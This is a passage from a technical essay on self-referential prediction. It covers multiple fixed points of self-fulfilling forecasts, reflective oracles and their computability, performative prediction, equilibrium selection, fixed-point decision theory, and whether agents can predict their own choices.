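Agreeing on a machine and a tape would settle the weights, but the equation P = F(P) could still have several solutions. Suppose a bank has three large depositors and fails if at least two of them withdraw their money. Each depositor reads the published probability of failure, p, and withdraws with probability p, independently of the others. All three withdraw with probability p³, and exactly two withdraw with probability 3p²(1 − p). The true chance of failure is therefore

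F(p) = 3p² − 2p³.

The equation F(p) = p simplifies to p(1 − p)(1 − 2p) = 0, so forecasts of 0, ½ and 1 are all self-consistent.

A forecaster who keeps announcing the latest failure rate will not stay near ½ for long. Starting from 0.4, the forecasts go to 0.352, 0.284, 0.197, 0.101 and 0.028. Starting from 0.6, they rise towards 1 in steps of the same size. The slope of F at ½ is 1.5, so each round multiplies a small error by about 1.5, which makes ½ an unstable, or repelling, fixed point. The slope at 0 and 1 is zero, so small errors there vanish almost at once and both fixed points are attracting.

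The formula is the same whether we forecast failure or survival, so it gives no reason to prefer either extreme. Switching between the two exchanges 0 and 1, so a selection rule that doesn't depend on the labels can only choose ½, the forecast that the bank would drift away from. Müller's argument from renaming outputs faced the same kind of symmetry. Choosing the lowest fixed point, which the Knaster–Tarski theorem guarantees for a map that preserves order, doesn't avoid the problem, because the result depends on which outcome we forecast. The lowest fixed point is certain survival if we forecast failure, and certain failure if we forecast survival.

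### A program that copies its forecast

Reflective oracles have the same problem. Suppose program K queries the oracle about whether K outputs 1 with probability above ½, then outputs the oracle's answer. If the oracle answers 1 with probability q, then K outputs 1 with probability q. The oracle is correct about K if q is 0 or 1. Setting q = ½ is also consistent, because K's probability then equals the threshold, where the oracle may answer randomly. No other value of q is consistent, so there are three solutions, whereas the contrarian program C had only one.

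Some programs allow infinitely many fixed points. If a program applies Eisenstat's halving procedure to itself, it outputs 1 with exactly the probability the oracle assigns to that output, so every probability from 0 to 1 is self-consistent.

If a program runs forever without consulting the oracle, the oracle can complete it just as freely. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* uses such a program to show that every probability distribution over infinite sequences is computable with some reflective oracle. We pick a distribution, let the oracle complete the program to match it, and use the stronger existence theorem to fill in the oracle's other answers. There are uncountably many distributions, but only countably many are computable with any one oracle, because there are only countably many programs. So there are uncountably many reflective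 oracles. It is an open question whether any distribution is computable with every reflective oracle but not by an ordinary program.

Good calibration doesn't narrow the choice. Kusum proves that, for any reflective oracle, the standard universal predictor built on it is calibrated on every sequence. If its forecasts fall between 0.6 and 0.7 again and again, the proportion of 1s after those forecasts ends up in that range too. (The exact statement gives less weight to forecasts near the ends of the range.)

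A prior defined through its own predictions can also have several solutions. In the earlier mixture of programs A and B, replace the contrarian B with a program B′ that outputs whatever the oracle answers. A still contributes ¾ × 0.6 = 0.45 to the forecast of a 1, and B′ has weight ¼. If the oracle says yes with probability q, then

ρ(1) = 0.45 + 0.25q.

The same programs with the same weights allow three priors. If the oracle always answers no, ρ(1) is 0.45, which is below 0.5, so no is correct. If it always answers yes, ρ(1) is 0.7, so yes is correct. If it answers yes with probability 0.2, ρ(1) is exactly 0.5, where the oracle may randomise.

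A reasoner may never learn from experience that other fixed points exist. Suppose B′ is producing the bits. If the oracle always answers yes, the sequence is all 1s, and if it always answers no, the sequence is all 0s. In either case, the reasoner's confidence that the next bit will be the same approaches certainty, and the reasoner sees no evidence against its prior.

Meulemans and colleagues left open whether the choice of weights always determines a unique reflective universal inductor. The copying program also shows that it does not. Give A a weight of 0.74 and B′ a weight of 0.25, and divide the remaining 0.01 among all the other programs. The existence proof still works if we fix the oracle's answer to B′'s first question in advance. If we fix it at "no", the forecast of a 1 is at most 0.46 whatever the other programs do, so "no" is correct. If we fix it at "yes", the forecast is at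 least 0.69, so "yes" is correct. These weights are contrived, and the question remains open for Solomonoff's weights on an ordinary machine.

### When there is only one solution

If a higher forecast never raises the true chance, F(p) − p falls as p rises, so it equals zero at most once. This is why opposing a forecast never produced more than one solution. There can be several solutions only if a higher forecast raises the true chance, and the effect is strong enough. If B′ had a weight below 1/6, for example, A alone would keep the forecast above ½, and "yes" would be the only correct answer.

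Stefan Banach's fixed-point theorem of 1922 makes "strong enough" precise. A map is a contraction if, for some fixed c below 1, the distance between any two outputs is at most c times the distance between their inputs. A contraction can have only one fixed point, because it would move two fixed points closer together, and fixed points don't move. Applying the map repeatedly from any starting point converges to that fixed point.

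*Performative Prediction* finds when retraining a model is a contraction. The condition involves three constants:

- ε limits how far the data can shift when the model changes by a given amount.
- β limits how fast the slope of the loss can change as the model or the data change.
- γ is the least curvature of the loss as the model changes.

Retraining multiplies the distance between two models by at most εβ/γ. If εβ/γ is below 1, there is exactly one stable model, and retraining converges to it. For a single forecast with a squared penalty, β and γ are both 2, so εβ/γ equals ε, which is the steepest slope of F. The condition holds for the straight-line bank, whose slope is 0.8, and fails for the bank with three depositors.

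A map can have a single fixed point without being a contraction. In a simplified version of an example from *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (2020), publishing a number x makes the true value 1 + εx. If ε is not 1, the only fixed point is x = 1/(1 − ε). When ε is 2, the fixed point is −1, but repeatedly replacing x with the resulting true value moves x away from −1 unless it started there. When ε is 1, there is no fixed point.

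A forecast can be the only solution and still be a bad one. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) constructs problems whose only stable model is the worst possible model, even though retraining converges to it. In these problems, the model's influence on the data is weak enough to make retraining a contraction, but more than half the limit for one. The straight-line bank is in that range, and its only honest forecast, 0.5, has the worst expected penalty. If we flatten the line while keeping it centred on 0.5, that forecast becomes the best one once the slope falls below 0.5.

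It is hard to make the map a contraction when the oracle answers exact questions, because a tiny change in a probability can reverse an answer. We could make the answers less sensitive by adding error, as we did with the regulator who misread forecasts. Suppose the oracle misreads ρ(1) by an amount spread evenly between −0.15 and 0.15. Its chance of saying yes then rises with a slope of at most 1/0.3. Since B′ has weight 0.25, the slope of the whole map is at most 0.25/0.3, or about 0.83. This is below 1, so the map is a contraction, and the only solution is now 0.7. But the oracle no longer gives the reasoner precise knowledge of its own predictions.

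### "I am provable"

Some self-referential equations in provability logic, the study of what theories can prove about their own proofs, have only one solution. In 1952 Leon Henkin asked whether a sentence that asserts its own provability is provable. Martin Löb answered yes in 1955. Löb's theorem says that if a theory of arithmetic proves "if s is provable, then s", it also proves s. Any sentence equivalent to its own provability satisfies this condition, so all such sentences are theorems and therefore equivalent to each other.

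Dick de Jongh, Giovanni Sambin and Claudio Bernardi extended this in the 1970s. If an equation defines a sentence in the language of provability logic, and the sentence refers to itself only inside claims about what is provable, then some sentence without self-reference solves the equation, and all solutions are provably equivalent.

A ladder is a simple model of why this works. On each rung, "provable" means true on every lower rung. The bottom rung has no rungs below it, so everything is provable there, including "I am provable". That sentence is therefore true on the bottom rung, and so on each rung above it in turn. "I am not provable" is false on the bottom rung and true on all the others. The lower rungs always determine what is true on the higher ones, so there is never a choice to make.

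If we replace "provable" with "more than 50 per cent probable", the fixed point is no longer unique. In Christiano's logic, a sentence equivalent to "my probability is above ½" can have probability 0, ½ or 1, just like program K. The logic lets a sentence refer directly to its own probability instead of to something at a lower level. Tarski's hierarchy of languages would restore the levels, but then the reasoner could not have beliefs that refer to themselves.

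### Tracing a path from a starting belief

Since every Nash equilibrium of a game with rational payoffs has a reflective oracle that produces it, a method for choosing equilibria would also help choose oracles. John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten developed the best-known method in *A General Theory of Equilibrium Selection in Games* (1988). Their tracing procedure starts from what each player would do given initial beliefs about the others, and gradually replaces those beliefs with what the others are actually doing.

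Suppose Ann and Bob want to meet and have to choose separately between a café and a park. Each gets 2 if they meet in the café, 1 if they meet in the park and 0 if they miss each other. There are three equilibria: both choose the café, both choose the park, or each chooses the café with probability ⅓.

Suppose Ann initially gives probability 0.5 to Bob choosing the café, and Bob initially gives probability 0.2 to Ann choosing it. For each t from 0 to 1, the procedure evaluates each player's options by giving weight t to the other player's current choice and weight 1 − t to the player's own initial beliefs.

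At t = 0, Ann expects 1 from the café and 0.5 from the park, so she chooses the café. Bob expects 0.4 from the café and 0.8 from the park, so he chooses the park. As t rises, Bob's values become

café: 2t + 0.4(1 − t), park: 0.8(1 − t),

which are equal at t = 1/6. Ann's become

café: 1 − t, park: t + 0.5(1 − t),

which are equal at t = 1/3. Bob therefore switches before Ann does. Once he has moved to the café, neither has a reason to change, and at t = 1 they meet there.

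If the initial probabilities are lowered to 0.4 for Ann and 0.1 for Bob, they start with the same choices as before, but Ann would now switch at t = 1/6 and Bob only at about t = 0.26. Ann goes to the park, and they end up in the equilibrium where each gets half the payoff.

The procedure thus needs a prior of its own. Harsanyi and Selten supply one by having Ann treat every possible value of Bob's belief about her as equally likely. Bob prefers the café whenever he gives more than ⅓ to Ann going there, so Ann gives a probability of ⅔ to Bob going there. Bob reasons the same way about Ann, and they meet in the café. But this is the principle of indifference, and its result depends on which quantity we spread probability evenly over. If Ann treats every value of the square of Bob's belief as equally likely, she gives a probability of 8/9 to Bob going to the café.

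The procedure can at least make the exact choice of prior matter less, because many starting beliefs lead to the same equilibrium. In the example of the bank with three depositors, a similar gradual replacement takes any starting forecast below ½ to 0 and any above ½ to 1, so someone must still choose which side of ½ to start on.

### Choosing the oracle that the players prefer

In 2017 Scott Garrabrant and several collaborators proposed choosing among reflective oracles according to the players' interests. The basic idea of these cooperative oracles is to rule out a fixed point if another would be better for everyone. Ann and Bob's oracle would then have to be one under which they both go to the café.

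For a fixed, finite list of players, some oracle always passes this test. The set of fixed points is compact, and we can represent a player's expected utility as an entry in the eval table. Some fixed point therefore maximizes total utility, and no other fixed point can be better for everyone.

Deciding which programs belong on the list is harder. A program may have preferences about an outcome it can't control. If we count all such programs, every oracle will be favored by at least one of them, so no oracle will be worse than another for everyone. Later versions of the proposal tried to limit these programs' influence and to allow infinitely many players.

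Their existence proof worked with strategies instead of oracles. Turning the resulting strategies back into an oracle ran into a problem with convexity. Suppose one player tosses a fair coin, and the other asks the oracle whether the coin player outputs 1 with probability above ½. After a no, the second player makes move 3. After a yes, it asks again, and makes move 1 after another yes or move 2 after a no. The true probability equals the threshold, so the oracle may say yes with any probability q. The three moves then have probabilities

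q², q(1 − q) and 1 − q.

With q = ½, the three moves have probabilities of 25, 25 and 50 per cent. With q = 1, the player always makes move 1. The strategy halfway between these two has probabilities of 62.5, 12.5 and 25 per cent. Move 1 has a probability of 62.5 per cent only when q is about 0.79, but then the other moves have probabilities of about 16.6 and 20.9 per cent. No oracle produces the halfway strategy, so the set of strategies that oracles can produce is not convex, and Kakutani's theorem does not apply to it.

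The existence proof for reflective oracles avoids this because it works through a program one step at a time, so it never averages whole strategies. For cooperative oracles, the translation works if each player's strategy varies continuously with the others' strategies, which again excludes perfect play in matching pennies.

Even a successful construction would leave some choices open. Keeping left, for example, serves the two drivers' interests as well as keeping right does. If Ann preferred the café and Bob the park, both meeting places would pass the test, and someone would have to decide whose preference counts for more.

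### Choosing the best score

We could ignore utilities and choose the fixed point with the best expected score as a forecast. At a fixed point the forecast equals the true chance, so the expected squared penalty is p(1 − p). This penalty shrinks as p moves away from ½ in either direction, so we would choose the fixed point farthest from ½, where the outcome is most predictable. For the mixture that contains B′, we would choose 0.7.

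For the bank with three depositors, the rule eliminates ½ but leaves a tie between certain failure and certain survival. For the earlier curved bank, forecasts of 0.1 and 0.9 both have an expected penalty of 0.09, so the rule ranks losing one bank in ten equal to losing nine in ten. This seems a serious defect in a rule for choosing what will happen.

The reasoner must still impose self-consistency before comparing scores, since even a proper scoring rule can reward a dishonest forecast. *Performative Prediction* gives an example with a biased coin. In one version, announcing ½ + θ makes the true chance of heads 0.6 + 0.2θ. The only self-consistent forecast is 0.625, but the forecast with the lowest expected squared penalty is about 0.667, which makes the true chance about 0.633. Exaggerating makes the forecast slightly less accurate but the coin more predictable. *Performative Prediction*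 proves that, under suitable conditions on the loss, the distance between the two kinds of forecast is at most proportional to ε, so they lie close together when the forecast has little influence.

A process that looks for fixed points need not find the one with the best score. Suppose a program asks an oracle whether the program outputs 1 with probability above 0.3. If the oracle answers yes, the program outputs 1 with probability 0.9, and if it answers no, the program outputs 0. The self-consistent probabilities of outputting 1 are 0, 0.3 and 0.9, and 0 has a perfect score. Suppose also that the oracle initially answers yes half the time, and that a training process repeatedly simulates the program many times and moves the oracle's probability of answering yes 1 per cent of the way towards the correct answer. The program initially outputs 1 about 45 per cent of the time, so yes is correct,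 and the oracle moves towards always answering yes. The program's probability of outputting 1 therefore approaches 0.9. If the oracle had started with a probability of answering yes below ⅓, the program's probability would have approached 0 instead. The starting point determines which fixed point the process approaches, as in the tracing procedure.

A prior also covers infinitely many questions, and one fixed point may score better than another on some questions but worse on others. To compare their total scores, we have to decide how much each question counts. These weights would then largely determine which prior we choose, when we wanted the fixed-point condition to determine it.

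### Choosing a fixed point as a decision

If several beliefs would each come true if held, a reasoner might adopt the one whose consequences it likes best. Abram Demski develops this idea in *FixDT*, short for "fixed-point decision theory". The agent has a map from probability distributions to probability distributions that describes how it thinks the world would respond to its beliefs. It must adopt one of the map's fixed points, choosing one with the highest expected utility. For the bank with three depositors, an agent that wants the bank to survive adopts a forecast of 0.

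The theory no longer needs to treat actions separately. If a robot's motor turns on whenever the robot is confident that it will, "the motor is on" and "the motor is off" are both self-consistent beliefs, and the robot acts by choosing which one to believe. Demski compares this to typing, where the fingers respond to what the typist expects them to type.

The agent then has to learn what it controls. This is difficult because it sees only what happens under the belief it adopts. Suppose the bank really follows F(p) = 3p² − 2p³, but the agent gives equal weight to F and to a false hypothesis, R(p) = (p + 1)/2, which moves every forecast halfway to 1. The average of the two maps has only one fixed point, p = 1, so the agent forecasts certain failure, and the bank fails. Under that forecast, F and R both make failure certain, so the agent gets no evidence against R and never discovers that it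 could have saved the bank.

Attracting fixed points should be easier to learn. If the agent's forecast for this bank is 0.55, the true chance of failure is about 0.57, so over time the evidence favours hypotheses that raise the forecast towards the attracting fixed point. Near a repelling fixed point, the evidence favours hypotheses that move the forecast away from it. But as *FixDT* points out, an attracting fixed point can be much worse than a repelling one.

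Whether beliefs move towards a fixed point or away from it depends on how the world responds to them. If a robot's belief of 0.6 that a motor will turn on gives the motor a 0.79 chance of doing so, and a belief of 0.79 gives it a 0.92 chance, beliefs move towards certainty, and the robot can learn to control the motor. If a belief of 0.9 gives it only a 0.76 chance, beliefs move back towards ½. An engineer could build motors that favour the better outcome, but the motor's design would then determine part of the decision.

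Biasing the forecasts is no better. *FixDT* describes a hypothetical news network whose reports influence bank runs. The network finds that slightly more runs occur than it forecast. If it corrects its forecasts honestly, both the forecasts and the number of runs rise steadily. If it cuts every forecast by 10 per cent to counter this, it no longer reports the probabilities it believes, and viewers may learn to add the 10 per cent back.

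A reviewer commenting under the article is more optimistic. The reviewer considers an agent that observes two systems, one of which responds to its beliefs while the other behaves like a fair coin. The agent doesn't know which is which and gives each possibility a weight of ½. If the response makes certainty attracting, the agent gradually learns from its observations which system follows its beliefs, and can then choose what that system does. The reviewer sees little harm in restricting the agent to attracting fixed points. That seems reasonable for a motor designed to be controllable, but less so for a bank run, where nobody has arranged for the good outcome to be attracting.

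In *FixDT*, the agent chooses among fixed points according to its own preferences. It still needs a prior, because it must start with weights on different maps, and in the bank example those weights determined whether survival was an option at all. The world might react to the agent's map as well as to the probabilities it adopts. The agent would then need beliefs about how the world responds to maps, and Demski leaves open how to stop the resulting regress.

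## Can such a prior be computed or approximated?

A reasoner can start from a fixed point only if that point can be computed or at least approximated. No program can compute a reflective oracle, and the reason involves only programs that never consult one.

Suppose an ordinary program M outputs 0, outputs 1 or runs forever, and a reflective oracle is asked whether M outputs 1 with probability above ½. The oracle must answer 1 if M outputs 1 and 0 if M outputs 0, but it may give either answer if M runs forever. Scott Aaronson named the task of giving such answers the consistent guessing problem in *Rosser’s Theorem via Turing machines*.

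If a program G solved this problem, we could write a program D that runs G on D's own code and outputs the opposite of G's answer. G always answers, so D always stops, and G is wrong about D. A program can't compute a reflective oracle's answer probabilities either, because rough estimates of them would be enough to guess consistently.

Consistent guesses would also let us extend a consistent theory to a complete one. Let M search for a proof and a refutation of some sentence in the theory, and output 1 if it finds a proof or 0 if it finds a refutation. If the guess about M is 1, the sentence has no refutation, so we can add it to the axioms without creating a contradiction. If the guess is 0, we can add its negation. Repeating this for every sentence would complete the theory. No program can do that for a theory that includes arithmetic, so no program can make consistent guesses. The coherent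 distributions in Christiano's logic are uncomputable for the same reason.

### Weaker than a halting oracle

A halting oracle makes consistent guessing easy, since we can check whether M halts and run it if it does. Taylor (2024), in *The consistent guessing problem is easier than the halting problem*, shows that no single program can solve the halting problem whichever consistent guesser it is given as an oracle.

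The low basis theorem, which Carl Jockusch and Robert Soare proved in 1972, gives a stronger result. An oracle is low if a halting oracle can determine which programs that consult the low oracle will stop. A low oracle cannot solve the halting problem. If it could, a halting oracle could determine which programs that consult a halting oracle will stop, and the usual diagonal argument rules that out.

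We can find a low guesser by searching a tree whose branches are growing lists of guesses, one guess per program. We cut off a branch as soon as a program on its list stops with an output that contradicts the guess. Then, for each program that might consult a guesser, we ask a halting oracle whether the tree still has infinite branches on which that program never stops. If it does, we keep only those branches; otherwise, the program stops on every remaining infinite branch. So before we have finished choosing the guesser, we know whether each program stops when it consults that guesser. At least one infinite branch survives the whole process.

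The same argument works for any infinite tree that a program can compute, as long as the program can also list the finitely many branches at each fork. Reflective oracles have such a tree, so some of them are low. Others can solve the halting problem. To construct one, we set aside a stuck program for each ordinary program and fix the oracle's answer about the stuck program at 1 if the ordinary program halts and 0 if it doesn't. We can do this because an oracle may complete a stuck program in any way. The stronger existence theorem then supplies the remaining answers.

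### A search that settles down

The existence proof for reflective oracles doesn't show how to find one. Leike and colleagues describe a search that converges to one, working from a list of all possible queries. At stage k, the candidates are tables that cover only the first k queries, and each query's probability of returning 1 must be a multiple of 2⁻ᵏ. Every stage has finitely many tables, but stage 10 already has about 10³⁰.

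To test a table, the search runs every program in the first k queries for k steps, using the table to answer any queries the programs make. Because the table's entries are rounded, the test lowers the probability of each answer by 2⁻ᵏ⁻¹ and abandons the run with the remaining probability. The output probabilities it computes therefore never exceed the true ones under any reflective oracle that rounds to this table. The table fails if, within k steps, a program outputs 1 with probability above its query's threshold but the table doesn't answer that query 1 with certainty. A matching rule covers the answer 0.

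The contrarian program C queries whether C outputs 1 with probability above ½, then outputs the opposite of the answer. Suppose that its query is among the first four and that C finishes within four steps. At stage 4, the possible entries are multiples of 1/16. If the entry is 7/16, the test's lower bound on the probability that C outputs 1 is 9/16 − 1/32 = 17/32. This is above ½, so the entry should have been 1, and the table fails. An entry of 9/16 also fails, by the same reasoning, and only ½ passes.

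When a table passes, the search looks for a passing table at the next stage that changes each existing entry by at most 2⁻ᵏ⁻¹. If it finds none, it backs up and tries another table. The search can always continue because a reflective oracle exists, and rounding it ever more finely gives an endless sequence of passing tables. Each stage has only finitely many tables, so the search can back up to it only finitely often, and the table at that stage eventually stops changing.

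The limit is a reflective oracle. If a program outputs 1 with probability above p, finitely many steps are enough to show this, and every table that passes from then on returns 1 for the query with probability 1.

*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* extends the search to programs with any finite number of outputs. The oracle's switching points for a program's outputs must then add up to one, so the test also has to reject tables that make this impossible. For example, a table fails if its entries are yes with certainty at thresholds of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.3 for a program's three outputs, because the switching points would add up to at least 1.1.

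The search also picks one of the many oracles that exist, but its choice depends only on the order in which it tries tables. Suppose two drivers use the oracle it converges to, and 0 means keeping left. They both keep left if the search tries small entries first, and right if it tries large ones first.

### What a provisional answer is worth

The search makes this oracle limit-computable. Leike and colleagues compare limit computation to an anytime algorithm, which we can stop at any time and get a preliminary answer. But no program can compute how long to wait for the final one. If a program could compute a time by which the first k entries had settled, we could run the search until then and read them off, so the oracle would be computable. A table that has stayed the same for a billion steps may still have no passing extension.

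This is a problem for reasoners who need to predict each other. If they stop the search at different times, they may hold tables from different branches of the tree. They can then mispredict each other, like the drivers with different oracles, even if each table is nearly self-consistent.

Logical inductors avoid part of this difficulty because a program can calculate their prices for any given day exactly. But their user also has to act on beliefs that have not yet converged.

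The result for reflective oracles is nevertheless better than anything known for AIXI. Wyeth and Hutter note that AIXI's exact choices may be one level harder than limit-computable, so even a program with a halting oracle could only approach them in the limit. A version of AIXI that uses the limit-computable reflective oracle has a randomised anytime algorithm. They see this as a reason to take reflective AIXI more seriously as a model of embedded agents, but they consider the model seriously limited because it still assumes unlimited computing power, which makes it unclear how it would apply to an agent that improves itself.

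### Between computable and limit-computable

The worlds that programs can generate with this oracle include every computable distribution and the uncomputable universal predictor built on the oracle. All the probabilities in these worlds are limit-computable.

The class still leaves out some limit-computable worlds. A program with a halting oracle can calculate any limit-computable probability to any accuracy, so at each step it could output a bit to which the universal predictor gives a probability of at most 0.6. The resulting sequence is limit-computable, but the predictor never learns it, so the sequence isn't in the class.

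A deterministic oracle cannot produce a class that contains its own best predictor in this way. For any such oracle A, Kusum describes a mixture of all the hypotheses that programs using A can approximate from below. The mixture's forecasts are limit-computable with A but not computable with A. A stronger oracle, which solves the halting problem for programs that use A, can compute those forecasts. But if the hypotheses can use the stronger oracle too, that oracle cannot compute the best predictor for the larger class.

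The tree argument also seems to answer an open question by showing that the classes of all reflective oracles share only the computable distributions. Given a distribution that no ordinary program can compute, we go through all the programs that might compute it with an oracle. If a program gives a wrong value on some surviving branch, we keep only the continuations of that branch. If it fails to give some value on a surviving infinite branch, we keep the branches where it never gives that value. One of these cases must hold, because otherwise the program would give every value correctly on all the surviving infinite branches. An ordinary program could then compute the distribution by exploring the tree until all the remaining branches agreed on each value. So some branch survives every program, and its oracle cannot produce the distribution.

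Less is known about the reflective universal inductor, the prior whose oracle answers questions only about that prior's predictions. It isn't computable, because it learns every computable sequence and no computable predictor can do that. Meulemans and colleagues prove that it exists using Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, so their proof doesn't give a method for finding it.

The search for reflective oracles doesn't carry over directly to the inductor, because it has to reject a bad table after finitely many steps. This works for a single program because running it longer can only raise the probability found so far for an output. The inductor's forecast is a ratio of two such totals, so it can fall as well as rise, and a table that seems to fail at one stage may be correct. A halting oracle would remove this obstacle, because it could calculate each program's output probabilities to any accuracy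 for any given table. The limit on each program's queries also makes these probabilities continuous, so a similar search should then converge. That would make some inductor at most one level harder than limit-computable.

### Finite oracles from games

Many problems need only a few of the oracle's answers. Suppose a finite list contains n queries, and each program in those queries calls the oracle at most B times, only on queries from the list. *Reflective Oracles* turns any such list into a game with n(2B + 1) players, each with two moves. In every Nash equilibrium, the first n players' probabilities form a table that is reflective on the list.

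A program J could query the oracle twice about whether J outputs 1 with probability above ½, then output 0 if both answers are yes and 1 otherwise. If the oracle returns yes with probability x, J outputs 1 with probability 1 − x². Always returning yes would make this probability 0, and always returning no would make it 1, so both would be wrong. The oracle must therefore randomise, which requires 1 − x² = ½, so x = 1/√2, or about 0.707.

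In the game, a main player represents the oracle's answer to J's query. The player receives the threshold, ½, for move 0 and the probability that J outputs 1 for move 1. The player therefore chooses move 1 if that probability is above ½, chooses move 0 if it is below ½, and may randomise if it equals ½, as a reflective oracle would.

But J needs two independent answers, and the main player makes only one move. If J used that move for both answers, it would output 1 with probability 1 − x, and the equilibrium would be x = ½. An oracle with x = ½ would be wrong, because J would output 1 with probability ¾ when it made two separate calls.

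The construction therefore adds a copy player for each call, and gives each copy an opponent whose job is to keep it honest. The copy earns 1 by making the same move as its opponent. The opponent earns 1 by playing 0 when the copy plays 1 and the main player plays 0, or by playing 1 when the copy plays 0 and the main player plays 1. If the main player chooses move 1 with probability s and the copy does so with probability g, the opponent expects

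g(1 − s) from move 0, and s(1 − g) from move 1.

The first amount exceeds the second by g − s. If g were greater than s, the opponent would always play 0 and the copy would match it, so g would be zero, a contradiction. If g were less than s, both would always play 1, so g would be one, also a contradiction. So g = s, and the copies provide independent answers with the right probability. J's game has five players, while a list of ten queries with up to five calls each needs 110 players.

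Any algorithm for finding Nash equilibria can then find the oracle's answers, but it may take a long time. A program can only approximate J's answer, because 1/√2 is irrational. In 2006, Constantinos Daskalakis, Paul Goldberg and Christos Papadimitriou proved that approximating an equilibrium is complete for PPAD, a class of problems in which a solution always exists but may be hard to find. An efficient method that worked for every game would also give an efficient way to approximate the fixed points that Brouwer's theorem guarantees. Most researchers doubt that such a method exists.

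### Oracles with a time limit

We could instead ask for an oracle that is correct only about programs that stop quickly. *Resource-Limited Reflective Oracles* explains why a time limit on each program isn't enough by itself. Suppose a program takes a number n, runs some other program M for n steps, and outputs M's result if M has stopped. Otherwise, it asks the oracle what the same program would output given 2ⁿ. Each run is short compared with the number it receives, so the oracle has to be correct about all of them. Starting from n = 10, the next run lasts up to 1,024 steps and the one after that up to 2¹⁰²⁴. If M ever stops, some run in the chain is long enough to reach its end, so the oracle would have to solve the consistent guessing problem.

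The remedy is to set one limit for the whole chain. The starting program receives an input of length n, and every program it asks about, directly or through further queries, must keep its running time and the length of its queries below f(n), for some function f fixed in advance. If a program exceeds the limit, the oracle may give any answer. Only finitely many queries fit within the limit, so a program can compute suitable answers.

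Programs with very little running time can still use the oracle to carry out a long calculation, as long as it needs only limited memory. The calculation is split into short pieces, and each program does a few steps, then queries the oracle for what the next program would output from there. *Resource-Limited Reflective Oracles* compares this to people passing a sheet of paper along a line, each adding a little work.

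One query can also replace a large search. Suppose a puzzle has 2²⁰ candidate solutions, about a million. A program tosses 20 coins to pick one and outputs 1 if it works. If any candidate works, the program outputs 1 with probability at least 2⁻²⁰, and otherwise it never does. A single query asking whether this probability exceeds 2⁻²¹ therefore reveals whether the puzzle has a solution.

These results are preliminary. Commenters thought the proof that such oracles exist lacked rigor and the argument about memory was unclear. Nobody in the discussion gave an upper limit on the oracle's power. The article suggests that the oracle could support a reflective version of AIXItl, a variant of AIXI with limits on program length and running time, but does not construct one.

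Using an oracle also shifts computation from the reasoner to the oracle. If queries can be 100 bits long, there are about 10³⁰ of them, and all their answers must be consistent. A reasoner with such an oracle can predict others like itself within its own time limit, which Soares's time-limited inductor could not do. But computing the oracle's answers may take far more time than any of the reasoners that use it have, so their world model still leaves out the machine that computes those answers.

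## Can an agent predict its own choice while making it?

A self-consistent prior assigns probabilities to everything that might happen, including the reasoner's own next action. Some philosophers think nobody can assign probabilities to their own options while still deciding between them. Wolfgang Spohn argued in the 1970s that it is absurd to assign probabilities to acts that we can perform or not as we please, and Isaac Levi summed up the view in the slogan "deliberation crowds out prediction".

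Bets provide one argument that an agent can't predict its own choice while making it. Suppose Carol prefers the lift but would take the stairs for $5. If a ticket pays $100 when she takes the stairs, she'll buy it for anything up to $95 and then take them. If the ticket pays only $1, she won't buy it at any price. Her betting prices suggest a probability of 0.95 in the first case and 0 in the second, so they don't seem to measure any belief about what she will do.

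Levi argued from rationality instead. If Carol is certain that she will choose rationally, and can work out that the lift is best, she is already certain that she won't take the stairs. Levi held that an option is no longer open to her once she is certain she won't take it, so she has nothing left to decide.

James Joyce replied in 2002 that the tickets change what Carol wants to do, which makes them a bad measure of her beliefs but doesn't show that she has none. He added that beliefs about our own acts are unusual because they can help make themselves true. Carol can come to believe that she'll take the stairs by deciding to, without first finding evidence in her past behaviour, much as the robot in *FixDT* acts by choosing what to believe about its motor. Alan Hájek defended the same position in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction* (2016).

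If an embedded reasoner left out the probabilities of its own choices, it would also leave gaps in its other beliefs. Suppose the stairs make Carol late with probability 0.4 and the lift with probability 0.1. If s is her probability of taking the stairs, her probability of being late is 0.4s + 0.1(1 − s). Without a value for s, she can't assign a probability to being late, or to anything that depends on it, such as what her colleagues will do while they wait. A prior over whole histories has to include all of these probabilities.

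### Deliberating to a fixed point

An agent's prediction of its own choice may change which choice looks best. Richard Jeffrey dealt with this in the 1983 edition of *The Logic of Decision* by separating the decision from the act. An act is ratifiable if an agent who had decided on it would still expect performing it to be at least as good as performing any alternative. A ratifiable act is a kind of fixed point, because deciding on it produces beliefs that support the same decision.

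Allan Gibbard and William Harper described a problem in 1978 that may have no ratifiable act. A man in Damascus learns that Death will come for him tomorrow, either there or in Aleppo, and that Death chooses the city by predicting him. Suppose that escaping is worth 10 and travelling to Aleppo costs 1. Death foresees the man's disposition, so if he goes to Aleppo with probability p, Death waits there with probability p. Holding Death's plans fixed, the values of the two acts are

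Aleppo: 10(1 − p) − 1 = 9 − 10p, Damascus: 10p.

If the man decides to go to Aleppo, p becomes 1. Going is then worth −1 and staying is worth 10, so he has a reason to stay. If he decides to stay, p becomes 0. Staying is then worth 0 and going is worth 9, so he has a reason to go.

Brian Skyrms, in *The Dynamics of Rational Deliberation* (1990), treated deliberation as a process that moves probability towards whichever act currently looks better. One of his rules first averages the values of the acts, weighted by their current probabilities. The excess of an act is the amount by which its value exceeds this average, or zero if it doesn't. The new probability of going to Aleppo is then

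(kp + excess of Aleppo)/(k + total excess),

where k measures the agent's caution. This map is continuous, so Brouwer's theorem guarantees a fixed point, and John Nash had used a similar map to prove that games have equilibria.

At the fixed point, both acts have the same value. Setting 9 − 10p equal to 10p gives p = 0.45, and each act is then worth 4.5. With k = 40, a man who starts at 0.2 moves to 0.27, 0.32 and 0.35, and gradually settles at 0.45. With k = 1, he overshoots, going from 0.2 to 0.84, then to 0.11 and 0.87, and never settles.

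Frank Arntzenius concluded in 2008 that deliberation of this kind ends in a state of belief rather than in an act. The rational man ends up with a probability of 0.45 for Aleppo, and the theory doesn't settle where he should go. Joyce (2012) agreed that the man should deliberate until his beliefs settle, but held that he may then pick either city, since both are equally good by his current beliefs. He may regret the choice afterward, but only because he then has information he lacked when he made it.

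Joyce permits the man to pick either city when their values are equal, but doesn't explain why his pick would match the odds he predicted. If he always breaks ties by staying, his disposition is to stay, so Death waits in Damascus and his predicted 0.45 chance of going to Aleppo was wrong. The prediction is correct only if he picks Aleppo 45 per cent of the time, and the equal values give him no reason to do that. The regulator who had to toss a coin with exactly the right bias had the same problem. For causal agents with a reflective oracle, the oracle's random answer provides the right odds.

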